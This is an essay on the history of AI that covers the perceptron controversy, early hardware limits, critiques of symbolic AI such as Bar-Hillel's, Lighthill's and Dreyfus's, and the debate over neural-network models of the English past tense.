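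Minsky and Papert had the competition for funds in mind when they wrote *Perceptrons*. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) tells a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, who stands for neural networks, so that her sister can keep ARPA's money. He admits to "some hostility" and says they were partly driven by seeing funds and effort wasted on misguided applications. But he denies that they meant to kill the field. He says that more than half of the book reports things perceptrons can do, and he blames its reception on a research culture looking for one universal mechanism of intelligence.

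Papert's denial deserves some caution, since he wrote it when networks were back in fashion. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had told the *New Yorker* that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared and that "our book put a stop to those". Both men may have been sincere. Their book does contain the positive results and careful qualifications that Papert describes, but it also calls the multilayer extension sterile.

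### A judgement that removes its own test

Once researchers abandon a paradigm as hopeless, the lack of new results looks like further evidence that they were right. In 1976 Newell and Simon cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their view that intelligence consists of symbol manipulation. Olazaran traces that absence partly to the closure of the perceptron controversy. If so, Newell and Simon were treating a consequence of the earlier judgement against perceptrons as new support for it.

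Paul Werbos worked out a version of backpropagation as a doctoral student at Harvard in about 1970. Most networks of the 1960s used units that were either fully on or fully off. A slight change to a weight usually has no effect on such a unit, so there is no useful error signal to send back. Werbos solved this problem by proposing units whose output varied smoothly. By his account, he took the idea to Minsky, who replied that every modeller knew neurons were all-or-nothing and that the work was not promising. His 1974 thesis applied the method to forecasting nationalism. In 1981 he asked for funding to use it in neural networks and was turned down.

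Control engineers had used calculations related to the missing method since the 1950s or 1960s, and Papert told Olazaran that everybody knew about hill-climbing. But this general knowledge did not help Widrow's and Rosen's groups, which had looked for a training rule for years. Someone had to see that the method applied, change the units to suit it and persuade others to try it. Werbos did the first two but had too little support to do the third.

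Still, funders cannot protect every unpopular idea in case it succeeds. Denicoff said he had often heard researchers claim that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough, and most of them were presumably wrong. Research on networks also continued through the 1970s in small groups in Europe, Japan and the United States, which worked mostly on models of memory and perception, far from the main centres of AI.

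The revival began with those groups. Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson brought some of them together at a meeting in La Jolla, California, in 1979, and a group formed around David Rumelhart in San Diego two years later. In 1985 David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published the Boltzmann machine, a network whose hidden units learned by a method borrowed from statistical physics. Olazaran considers it the first successful solution to multilayer learning. Backpropagation followed in 1986. Minsky and Papert repeated their objections, but this time researchers had working examples, cheap computers to run them on and growing doubts about how symbolic AI was handling speech and vision.

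The Office of Naval Research had supported the San Diego group when, as one of its officials put it, nobody was sure the work would amount to anything. A few modest grants paid for the test without anyone having to reverse the whole field's judgement. This is a good argument for keeping some money outside the favoured paradigm.

### What early computers could have trained

Minsky and Papert differed on whether anyone could have used backpropagation had it been available in the 1960s. Papert wrote that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease", while Minsky told Olazaran that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive.

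A rough calculation can test both views. The IBM 704, on which Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron in 1958, could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second but only 4,000 to 5,000 multiplications. Training needs roughly equal numbers of each, so 6,000 operations a second is a reasonable working rate. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, peaked at about three million floating-point operations a second, so one million is a reasonable working rate. In the 1986 experiments, a network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 pattern presentations. The symmetry network's 1,425 passes come to 91,200 presentations. For networks this small, 100 operations per presentation is a fair allowance. For the larger systems, the totals are the training compute estimates given earlier.

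| Network | Operations to train | Time on an IBM 704 | Time on a CDC 6600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, 1986 | 2 × 10⁵ | 37 seconds | under a second |
| Symmetry, 1986 | 9 × 10⁶ | 25 minutes | 9 seconds |
| NetTalk, 1987 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 22 weeks | 22 hours |
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | 2 × 10¹³ | 106 years | 8 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 million years | 16,000 years |

Papert was clearly right about the small demonstrations, which were held back by the lack of a method rather than by slow computers. A computer of 1958 could have trained the exclusive-or network within minutes. Even NetTalk, which learned to pronounce English text, would have needed less than a day on the best machine of the mid-1960s.

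Special-purpose hardware might have done more. If a machine like Minos could have used each of its 6,600 weights 10,000 times a second, a speed that magnetic-core circuits of the period could apparently reach, it would have performed 66 million operations a second, enough for TD-Gammon's training in three or four days. This estimate is optimistic, because Minos had no circuits for sending errors backwards and its analogue weights may not have been precise enough for many tiny adjustments.

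These figures also leave out much of what research requires. They cover one successful training run, but people usually need many failed runs to find settings that work. A CDC 6600 cost millions of dollars, and few connectionists could have booked one for a day, let alone for eight months. The SRI group had no digital computer until June 1964, late in the Minos project. Data would have been another obstacle for NetTalk, which needed a machine-readable pronunciation dictionary, though TD-Gammon generated its own data by playing against itself. Minsky's answer is therefore reasonable for anything much larger than the toy examples.

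With the right method, then, connectionists could probably have answered the charge that multilayer learning was sterile, and done so fifteen or twenty years earlier, but they could not have produced the image recognition of 2012. An earlier discovery might have kept more people in the field, but their networks would still have been small, and they would still have faced Minsky and Papert's objection that results on small problems are weak evidence about large ones.

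### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, made a general argument about the role of equipment in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She says a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of a late winner. Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another, while a network needs huge numbers of similar multiplications that can run side by side. Graphics processors, developed for video games, do this very well. She also argues that languages such as LISP made symbolic programs easier to write. She worries that today's chips are so specialised for neural networks that the next good idea may not be tested fairly.

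The hardware lottery helps explain why networks stayed small for so long, but it is less convincing for the 1960s. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Rosen built hardware specifically for neural networks and still could not train a second layer. The lack of general-purpose computers may have hurt them, though, because a simulation is much quicker to change than wiring. Rosen recalled that, without a computer, his group had to build everything from scratch to run an experiment.

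The role of luck is also debatable. Circuits were expensive, and a conventional computer makes good use of them by running many different programs on one small processor. A neural network uses nearly all its weights to compute each answer, so it needs either much more circuitry or much more time. Buyers who wanted to run a payroll had good reason to prefer conventional computers. Once networks proved useful, manufacturers began to design chips for them, so suitable hardware is a result of success as well as a cause.

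It is also hard to tell which ideas failed only because they lacked suitable hardware. To show that an idea was as good as its rivals, someone has to run it on hardware that suits it. Until then, people can blame any failure on the hardware. Backpropagation escapes this objection only because people eventually ran it on suitable machines.

### Memories from 1989

Much of this history depends on what people remembered a quarter of a century later. Widrow, for example, dated Hoff's departure for Intel to about 1965 or 1966, but Intel was founded in 1968. The error is minor, but it is a reason not to rely on interviews for the exact order of events. Colleagues also disagreed about Rosenblatt's finances. One said in 1971 that hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had disappeared after Congress restricted military research funding for 1970, while Denicoff remembered small grants and earlier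 refusals.

An account is more persuasive when opponents agree on it. When Olazaran asked Minsky about funding in the 1960s, Minsky mentioned, unprompted, someone who had thought of backpropagation early on, but he could not recall the name until Olazaran suggested Werbos. We can therefore be fairly confident that Minsky and Werbos discussed the idea. We can be much less certain about exactly what Werbos showed him and how well it would have worked.

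The shared failure to train several layers was recorded at the time, not invented afterwards. Nilsson wrote in a 1965 book that no efficient training procedures were known for adjusting both layers at once, and J. K. Hawkins had said much the same in a 1961 review.

It is harder to establish how much weight researchers gave at the time to the lack of a method for training earlier layers. By 1989 it was widely known that backpropagation had revived the field, so its absence was a natural explanation for the earlier collapse. Rosenblatt had died by then, but his 1962 list of fifteen problems survives. It includes the training of earlier layers among the "mopping-up" operations. The problems that baffled him most were how to separate a figure from its background and how to recognise abstract relations.

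## The limits of symbolic AI, lifted and lasting

Critics were drawing similar conclusions about symbolic AI while Widrow and Rosen were still struggling with their networks. Symbolic programs handled parity and connectedness easily, but they failed at ordinary language, at searches that grew too large to finish, and at tasks that depend on knowledge people rarely write down. We can now see which of these failures lasted.

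### Machine translation

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed that a computer could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, thought by 1960 that fully automatic translation was hopeless. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are.

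Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make this choice between meanings of "pen". A list of the neighbouring words is not enough, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but use "pen" in different senses.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because there is no end to what people know. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious plan for making a machine do the same.

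Bar-Hillel also warned against reading too much into partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English translations. A program that settles the translation of sixteen words and leaves three options for each of the other four has cut the number to 3⁴ = 81, so the job looks almost finished. He expected the remainder to take many times the effort already spent, and a few per cent to be permanently unachievable.

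Bar-Hillel's claims varied in strength. In 1960 he wrote mostly about the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1962) was quite certain that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of a qualified translator, but he also said the field was stuck unless it radically changed its whole approach. Oettinger (1963), a translation researcher at Harvard, broadly agreed with the critique.

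Oettinger then joined the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed the research for the three American agencies that had funded it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that machine translation of general scientific text had not been achieved without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another rendered cells of various tissues as "cages of different fabrics". In a reading test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. A 1954 demonstration had produced far more readable English, but only from simple or selected sentences.

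ALPAC's case was largely economic. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, although there was no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translations, while contract translators charged $33. The committee thought a quick breakthrough very unlikely, but it did not claim that machines would never translate well. Its chairman recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on basic research into language and computers. Even so, Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions had translation projects. Locke (1975) wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still could not predict meaning.

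Rule-based translation worked where the subject was narrow enough. From 1977, the METEO system translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. For general text, the breakthrough came from outside symbolic AI. In the late 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, the IBM group that had worked on speech extended its statistical methods to translation. Its program learned from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. To translate a French sentence, it looked for the English sentence with the highest product of two probabilities: how likely the English sentence was on its own, and how likely the French sentence was given the English one. The group didn't have to write a grammar or give the program facts about the world, such as the size of a playpen.

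This method made fewer mistakes but left Bar-Hillel's problem unsolved. Neural networks came closer to solving it because they represent each word based on the rest of the sentence, including word order. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016 and reported about 60% fewer errors than its statistical system made on a sample of simple sentences. Large language models have since learned much general knowledge from text, including the usual sizes of things. Bar-Hillel's own sentence is now a poor test because it has been in textbooks for decades. Translators still act as his human editor, checking contracts and medical documents.

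Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that the methods of 1960 could not supply it. But he wrongly assumed that the only options were the ones he could think of, a bigger dictionary or an encyclopedia compiled for the machine. Removing the shortfall took a different paradigm and more text and compute than anyone had in 1960.

### The combinatorial explosion

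Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, for an outsider's view of the field. His survey, which took him two months, appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He called machine translation the most notorious disappointment, but as a mathematician he singled out a more general cause of failure, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a search has to consider grows rapidly.

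Suppose that a program has ten choices at each step and can check a million sequences of choices a second.

| Steps | Sequences with 10 choices per step | Time to check them | Time with 3 choices per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | under a thousandth of a second |
| 9 | 1 billion | 17 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days | half a second |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 14 seconds |
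| 18 | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 years | 6 minutes |

With ten choices per step, a computer a million times faster can search only six steps further in the same time. Lighthill concluded that in theorem proving, this combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out any benefit from faster machines. If this were true of symbolic AI in general, waiting for better hardware would be useless. Reducing the number of choices helps much more. With three choices per step, a program can search eighteen steps ahead in less time than it needs to search nine steps with ten choices.

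John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, made roughly this reply in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointing out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. But Lighthill had already considered heuristics. He observed that they worked only when a programmer had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular task, so he credited the programmer with the intelligence.

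Lighthill reached a similar verdict on a program he admired, Terry Winograd's system for conversing about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about this tiny world, and Lighthill expected combinatorial explosion to prevent it from being extended much further. His survey led to a loss of confidence in British AI that lasted almost a decade.

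### Chess

Lighthill recommended judging the field's prospects by chess, because computer manufacturers had a commercial interest in beating a strong human player and had put substantial resources into trying. After about twenty-five years of work, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and masters beat them easily.

Hubert Dreyfus had already offered an explanation for such results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that early successes had misled researchers into thinking that all intelligent activities differ only in complexity. He divided these activities into four types and held that programs could handle only two of them. Significant progress on the other two, he argued, would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain. He thought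 that a good chess player senses which part of the board matters before calculating, whereas a program can only calculate.

The record seemed to support Dreyfus. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) recalls two examples from his book *What Computers Can't Do*: a program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and in 1965 still no program could beat an amateur. In 1967, Dreyfus lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt. He called himself a rank amateur, so the game was no evidence that machines could reach mastery, but it did show that a true statement about existing programs could go out of date within two years.

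Some of his opponents also doubted that faster calculation would be enough. McCarthy expected that a program would need to recognise patterns and chess ideas, and break a position into smaller problems, to play at master level. He bet £250 that programs would get well beyond amateur level by 1978, and lost. The machine that eventually beat the world champion relied mostly on tree search, which he had thought insufficient.

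That machine was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. It had 480 chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match, with a peak of 330 million (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). In three minutes it could search every line of play about twelve moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines further.

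Speed alone could not have done this. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are 35¹², or 3.4 × 10¹⁸, sequences of twelve moves. At Deep Blue's average speed, checking them all would take about 850 years. The solution was alpha-beta search, a technique from the 1950s. If a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then discovers that it could lose its queen after a different move, it can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If the program always considers the best moves first, it needs to check only about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, sequences, which takes Deep Blue half a minute.

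The explosion therefore remained, but its growth had slowed enough for faster hardware to make a difference. Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, had searched about 700,000 positions a second, so Deep Blue was some 180 times faster. Chess knowledge mattered too. After an earlier Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, Campbell and colleagues more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but they spent most of their time on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. They increased its features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, partly to address weaknesses a grandmaster had exposed. IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* attributes the machine's skill to "brute force", which leaves out much of this work.

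Better methods later reduced the need for speed. According to Fandom's *Deep Blue*, in 2006 the program Deep Fritz searched 17 to 18 moves deep on an ordinary personal computer while examining only 8 million positions a second. These depths are not directly comparable with Deep Blue's, since modern programs skip many lines that Deep Blue would have checked, but being able to skip them safely is an advance in method.

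Dreyfus was wrong about the ceiling, at least for chess, because a conventional digital computer beat the best human player without any change of paradigm. His description of human skill has held up better. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to choose promising moves, had beaten a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero did something like the sensing that Dreyfus thought programs lacked, but it ran on digital chips, so the problem had been the method rather than the type of computer.

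Robots also proved more capable than Dreyfus expected. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In the 1980s, Russell Andersson built a robot at Bell Laboratories that could play the game.

### Planning and logical satisfiability

Chess might have been a special case, since it has fixed rules and attracted unusual investment. Planning programs face a more general version of the same difficulty because they have to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, as in the jug puzzle. Lighthill believed that such programs needed human estimates of how far each situation was from the goal.

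In the late 1990s Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner showed that a planner could calculate useful heuristics of its own, the estimates that guide its search. Their program solves an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything, so a van that drives from one town to another counts as being in both. The planner quickly finds how many actions this version would take and uses that number to decide which real situations to explore first. The same calculation works for deliveries, factory schedules or stacks of blocks, so nobody has to supply a new heuristic for each. A person still has to describe the actions, but the method greatly weakens Lighthill's objection.

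Progress on logical satisfiability, or SAT, was more dramatic. SAT is the problem of determining whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a given set of logical conditions. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. Programs of the 1960s set one variable at a time, worked out the consequences and backed up when they hit a contradiction. But they could hit the same contradiction repeatedly in different parts of the search.

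João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published an influential remedy in 1996. When their solver reaches a contradiction, it traces which earlier choices caused it and records a new condition forbidding that combination. If three choices are incompatible, the new condition rules out an eighth of all possible combinations at once. Later solvers are faster and choose the next variable better, and they now routinely handle chip-design problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that, however the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured with two colours, some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² will share a colour. The number of possible colourings has more than 2,300 digits, but the computation took two days on 800 processor cores.

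These advances came mainly from methods within symbolic AI, though faster computers also helped. Researchers have separated the two effects by running old chess and SAT programs on new machines. The combinatorial explosion still occurs on some problems. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning these solvers use, needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with only one in each. This is obvious to people, and a program that can count proves it easily. SAT also belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most specialists doubt that one exists. If none does, neural networks can't solve every case quickly either.

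Lighthill refused to forecast beyond the end of the century. Within that period he was right that no general-purpose system would handle a large body of knowledge and learn for itself. He was wrong about several tasks. For example, he thought machine recognition of handwritten characters was completely out of reach, but neural networks were reading handwritten cheques by 1996. He had judged the tasks by the methods he knew, much as Bar-Hillel had.

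### Hand-coded knowledge

Lighthill found that programs did well when they contained detailed knowledge of a subject, and expert systems started from the same idea. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. One of its several hundred rules was, in effect, that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is streptococcus. To test a diagnosis, MYCIN searched for rules that would support it, then for rules that would establish those rules' conditions, and prompted the doctor for anything it could not infer.

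In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of the Stanford doctors. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, partly because a consultation took too long.

The more basic problem was brittleness, a system's tendency to fail badly just outside the area its rules cover. McCarthy gave an example in 1984. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of the disease first. MYCIN had no rules about dehydration and did not account for the possibility that a patient could die during treatment.

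The main difficulty with XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was upkeep. From 1980 it checked customers' computer orders, added missing parts and worked out how to fit everything into the cabinets. Digital estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But the product range kept changing, and XCON grew from fewer than a thousand rules to more than 6,000. By the late 1980s engineers were revising about half of them every year, and each revision could affect how other rules behaved.

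Dreyfus and the computer scientist Douglas Lenat drew opposite conclusions from these failures. Dreyfus thought that common sense was a kind of skill that no list of facts could capture. Lenat thought that the lists were simply too short. In 1984 he began Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. He hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn mostly by reading. Cyc was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, with software for drawing inferences from it.

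Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would require 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, it eventually took about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never became able to learn mainly by itself. The column in Communications of the ACM concludes that efforts to encode background knowledge systematically have failed.

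Cyc is the closest symbolic AI has come to a large scaling experiment. Its builders entered about a hundred times as many statements as Lenat had first thought necessary, and it still lacked general common sense. This is strong evidence that writing knowledge by hand, at any affordable scale, doesn't produce general common sense. It is weaker evidence about symbolic AI as a whole, because Cyc was one project with one design and published few test results that outsiders could compare. The systems that did acquire broad everyday knowledge were neural networks, which learned it from text people had written for other purposes.

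### Symbolic successes under other names

Defenders of symbolic AI object that this history leaves out its successes. In the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, people used the term "expert system" for almost any system that applied encoded rules to a complex process. After the market collapsed, developers kept building such systems but called them business logic. Rule-based automation also became central to network security. Video games still often find routes with A*, a search method that the SRI group devised during the Shakey project. By the early 2000s, AI research on problems with many interlocking constraints had produced techniques useful throughout industry.

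This is a fair complaint about reputation. If people stop calling a method AI once it works, the methods still called AI will always look unsuccessful. But the complaint can be taken too far. A payroll program also applies rules, yet it does little to support Newell and Simon's claim that manipulating symbols is sufficient for general intelligence. Most of the successes are in areas where people can state the rules exactly and the rules change slowly.

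Mathematics is one of those areas. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write proofs in a formal language, and a small core of symbolic code checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible next steps explodes as Lighthill described. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a neural network to suggest promising steps and Lean to check them. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which also combined a neural network with a symbolic reasoner, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

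Whether hybrids of this kind vindicate symbolic AI depends on how one defines the paradigm. They do show that its main strength, the ability to check an answer exactly, was worth keeping despite its old weakness in choosing among too many possibilities.

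## Network failures on human language tasks, 1986 to 2023

Language seemed to give supporters of symbolic AI their best case against neural networks. Someone who learns the verb "to google" can say "googled" without ever having heard it, as if applying a rule to a symbol. Networks of the 1980s often failed at such tasks, and critics argued that they lacked something only symbols could supply. This argument combines the claim that networks cannot produce the behaviour with the claim that they cannot explain how people produce it. A better network could refute the first claim. The second is harder to settle, because a network could give the same answers as a person and still work quite differently from a human mind.

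### The past-tense model of 1986

Children learning English first use a few common past tenses correctly, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later they add the regular ending to new verbs and to some they already knew, producing "comed" and "goed". Eventually they master both kinds. Many linguists took the errors as evidence that children acquire a rule, since they are unlikely to have learned "comed" from adults.

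In 1986 the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland offered another explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape a rule can describe even though the wax doesn't contain that rule. To support the idea, they built a network that received the sound of a verb and had to produce the sound of its past tense.

Verbs vary in length, but Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network had a fixed number of inputs, so they broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. "Came" becomes start-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-end. With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible groups, and connecting every input group to every output group would have required nearly two billion weights. They instead described the groups by broader features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type, and kept 460 of these. Connecting 460 inputs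 to 460 outputs required 211,600 weights. The network was a perceptron with no hidden layer, trained by Rosenblatt's rule, although Rumelhart published his work on backpropagation in the same year, 1986.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten passes on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 passes. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped at once. For about twenty passes the network favoured forms like "gived" over the correct ones, then slowly recovered. This sequence roughly matched the children's three stages, though no one had given the network a rule.

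The network did less well on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It got over 90% of the sound features right, but a word with most of its features right can still be wrong. When its output could be any string of sounds, the correct form was the only strong candidate for 48 of the 72 new regular verbs. For six of the 72, including "jump" and "soak", there was no strong candidate. For two new irregular verbs, it produced "wept" and "clung" alongside "weeped" and "clinged".

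Computing time limited even this small study. Training took 260 hours, and the free-choice test took another 28. The pair estimated that using free choice throughout training would have taken more than three years.

### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a very long critique. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, called the model a tour de force because it made precise predictions, and then argued that most of them were wrong. Some of its past tenses were bizarre:

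| Verb | The network's past tense |
|---|---|
| mail | membled |
| squat | squakt |
| tour | toureder |
| type | typeded |

Pinker and Prince counted 20 serious failures among the 72 new regular verbs, or 28%, including the six verbs with no clear answer. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that children make mistakes too. Pinker and Prince answered that children outgrow their mistakes, and that no adult is stumped by the past tense of "soak". They compared the model to a theory of the car engine that could explain only why the engine fails to start on cold mornings.

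Several of Pinker and Prince's objections concerned the coding of words into groups of three sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight. Both words break into the same set of groups, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt", which differ only in the order of their sounds, have no groups in common, so the network treated them as unrelated. Pinker and Prince also objected to how the network produced the three stages. Its performance dropped after it was suddenly given many regular verbs, whereas the proportion of regular verbs in the speech children hear stays roughly constant.

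Pinker and Prince's most general objection was that the network had no variables. In the rule "add -ed to the stem", "stem" stands for any verb, however it sounds. The network had learned only responses to particular sound features, so it could fail on a verb whose features were unfamiliar or called for conflicting responses. Pinker and Prince also sketched a simple rule-learning program that strengthens a rule each time it meets an example and lets rival rules compete. It would show some of the same childlike patterns as the network, so those patterns were not good evidence for networks over rules.

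These were serious objections to the 1986 model, but the pair also attributed many of the failures to connectionist architecture in general and concluded that the facts of language were good evidence for rules. The model was a poor basis for that conclusion because it was a single-layer perceptron with an unusual way of coding words. Connectionists already had networks with hidden layers and could code words differently.

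### A retest with a modern network

Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the task with an encoder-decoder, a design developed for machine translation. One network reads the verb one sound at a time, and a second produces the past tense one sound at a time, using attention to access the original verb. This design keeps sounds in order and accepts words of any length, so it can distinguish "algal" from "algalgal", which the earlier model could not.

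They used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and held back a random tenth for the final test. For comparison, they ran a symbolic program that the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had published in 2003. The program learns many rules of varying scope, such as the vowel change in "read", "lead" and "breed", and gives each a confidence score.

| System | New regular verbs correct | New irregular verbs correct | All new verbs correct |
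|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder network | 98.9% | 28.6% | 95.1% |
| Albright and Hayes's rule learner | 100% | 0% | 94.5% |

The later network produced the correct past tense for almost 99% of new regular verbs, compared with 67% (48 of 72) for the 1986 model. It made no errors like the earlier model's "membled". When it got an irregular verb wrong, it regularised it, as in "throwed", as a person who had never heard the verb probably would. Its few errors on regular verbs were small vowel changes, such as "thun" for "thinned".

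This answers the claim that networks cannot learn the English past tense, but it doesn't show that they learn it much better than symbolic programs. The overall scores differed by only two or three verbs out of about 400. The network had a clearer advantage on irregular verbs it had seen in training, which it learned almost perfectly. The rule learner never gave an irregular form as its first choice, even for verbs in its training set.

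We also can't determine from the retest how much of the improvement came from compute, because Kirov and Cotterell changed the design and trained on nearly eight times as many verbs as Rumelhart and McClelland. But the confusion between "algal" and "algalgal" was a problem of method, since no amount of compute could have separated two words with identical codes.

The new network only partly answered other criticisms. It did not go through the broad three-stage pattern, but its output for individual verbs did switch back and forth during training, for example between "clung" and "clinged". Some researchers have reported a similar pattern in children. The set of verbs was fixed, so the switching did not depend on adding many regular verbs halfway through training.

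Invented verbs are a more demanding test because they have no correct past tense to memorise. Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tense of verbs such as "rife" and recorded how many said "rifed" and how many "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell compared these proportions with their network's probabilities, using a rank correlation in which 1 means both put the forms in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, against 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule learner.

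That advantage did not hold up when Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting weights. Every run learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlations with human answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell had reported only one run, apparently an unusually good one.

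People also differ from one another, so Corkery and colleagues treated 50 networks as 50 participants and pooled their answers. The pooled answers had a correlation with people's answers of 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. For the past tense of the invented verb "chind", people most often left the word unchanged, while the pooled networks preferred "chound". Albright and Hayes's program, by then 16 years old, fitted the human data best on six of eight measures.

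Stopping the training early, after ten passes, gave the highest correlations with human responses (0.47 and 0.50), but the networks then got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right. Corkery and colleagues allowed that other designs might do better. Their result is still a clear example of a network that can do a task well without being a good model of how people do it.

### The systematicity argument

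In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general case against connectionism, which did not depend on the errors of any one network. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others that rearrange its parts.
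2. The best explanation is that thoughts are built from reusable symbols, and that the mind processes them according to their structure. The same symbol for John appears in both thoughts.
3. A connectionist network needs no such parts. It is as easy to build a network that can represent only the first thought as one that can represent both.
4. Connectionism therefore does not explain systematicity. If a network does have symbols with the right structure, the symbols explain it, and the network is merely the hardware they run on.

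The last step makes the argument very hard to refute by experiment. A critic can count a network's failure on a test of systematicity as confirmation that networks are inadequate, and can explain a success by saying that the network must have implemented a symbol system. This position is defensible as a claim about explanation, but it gives no reason to expect networks to perform badly.

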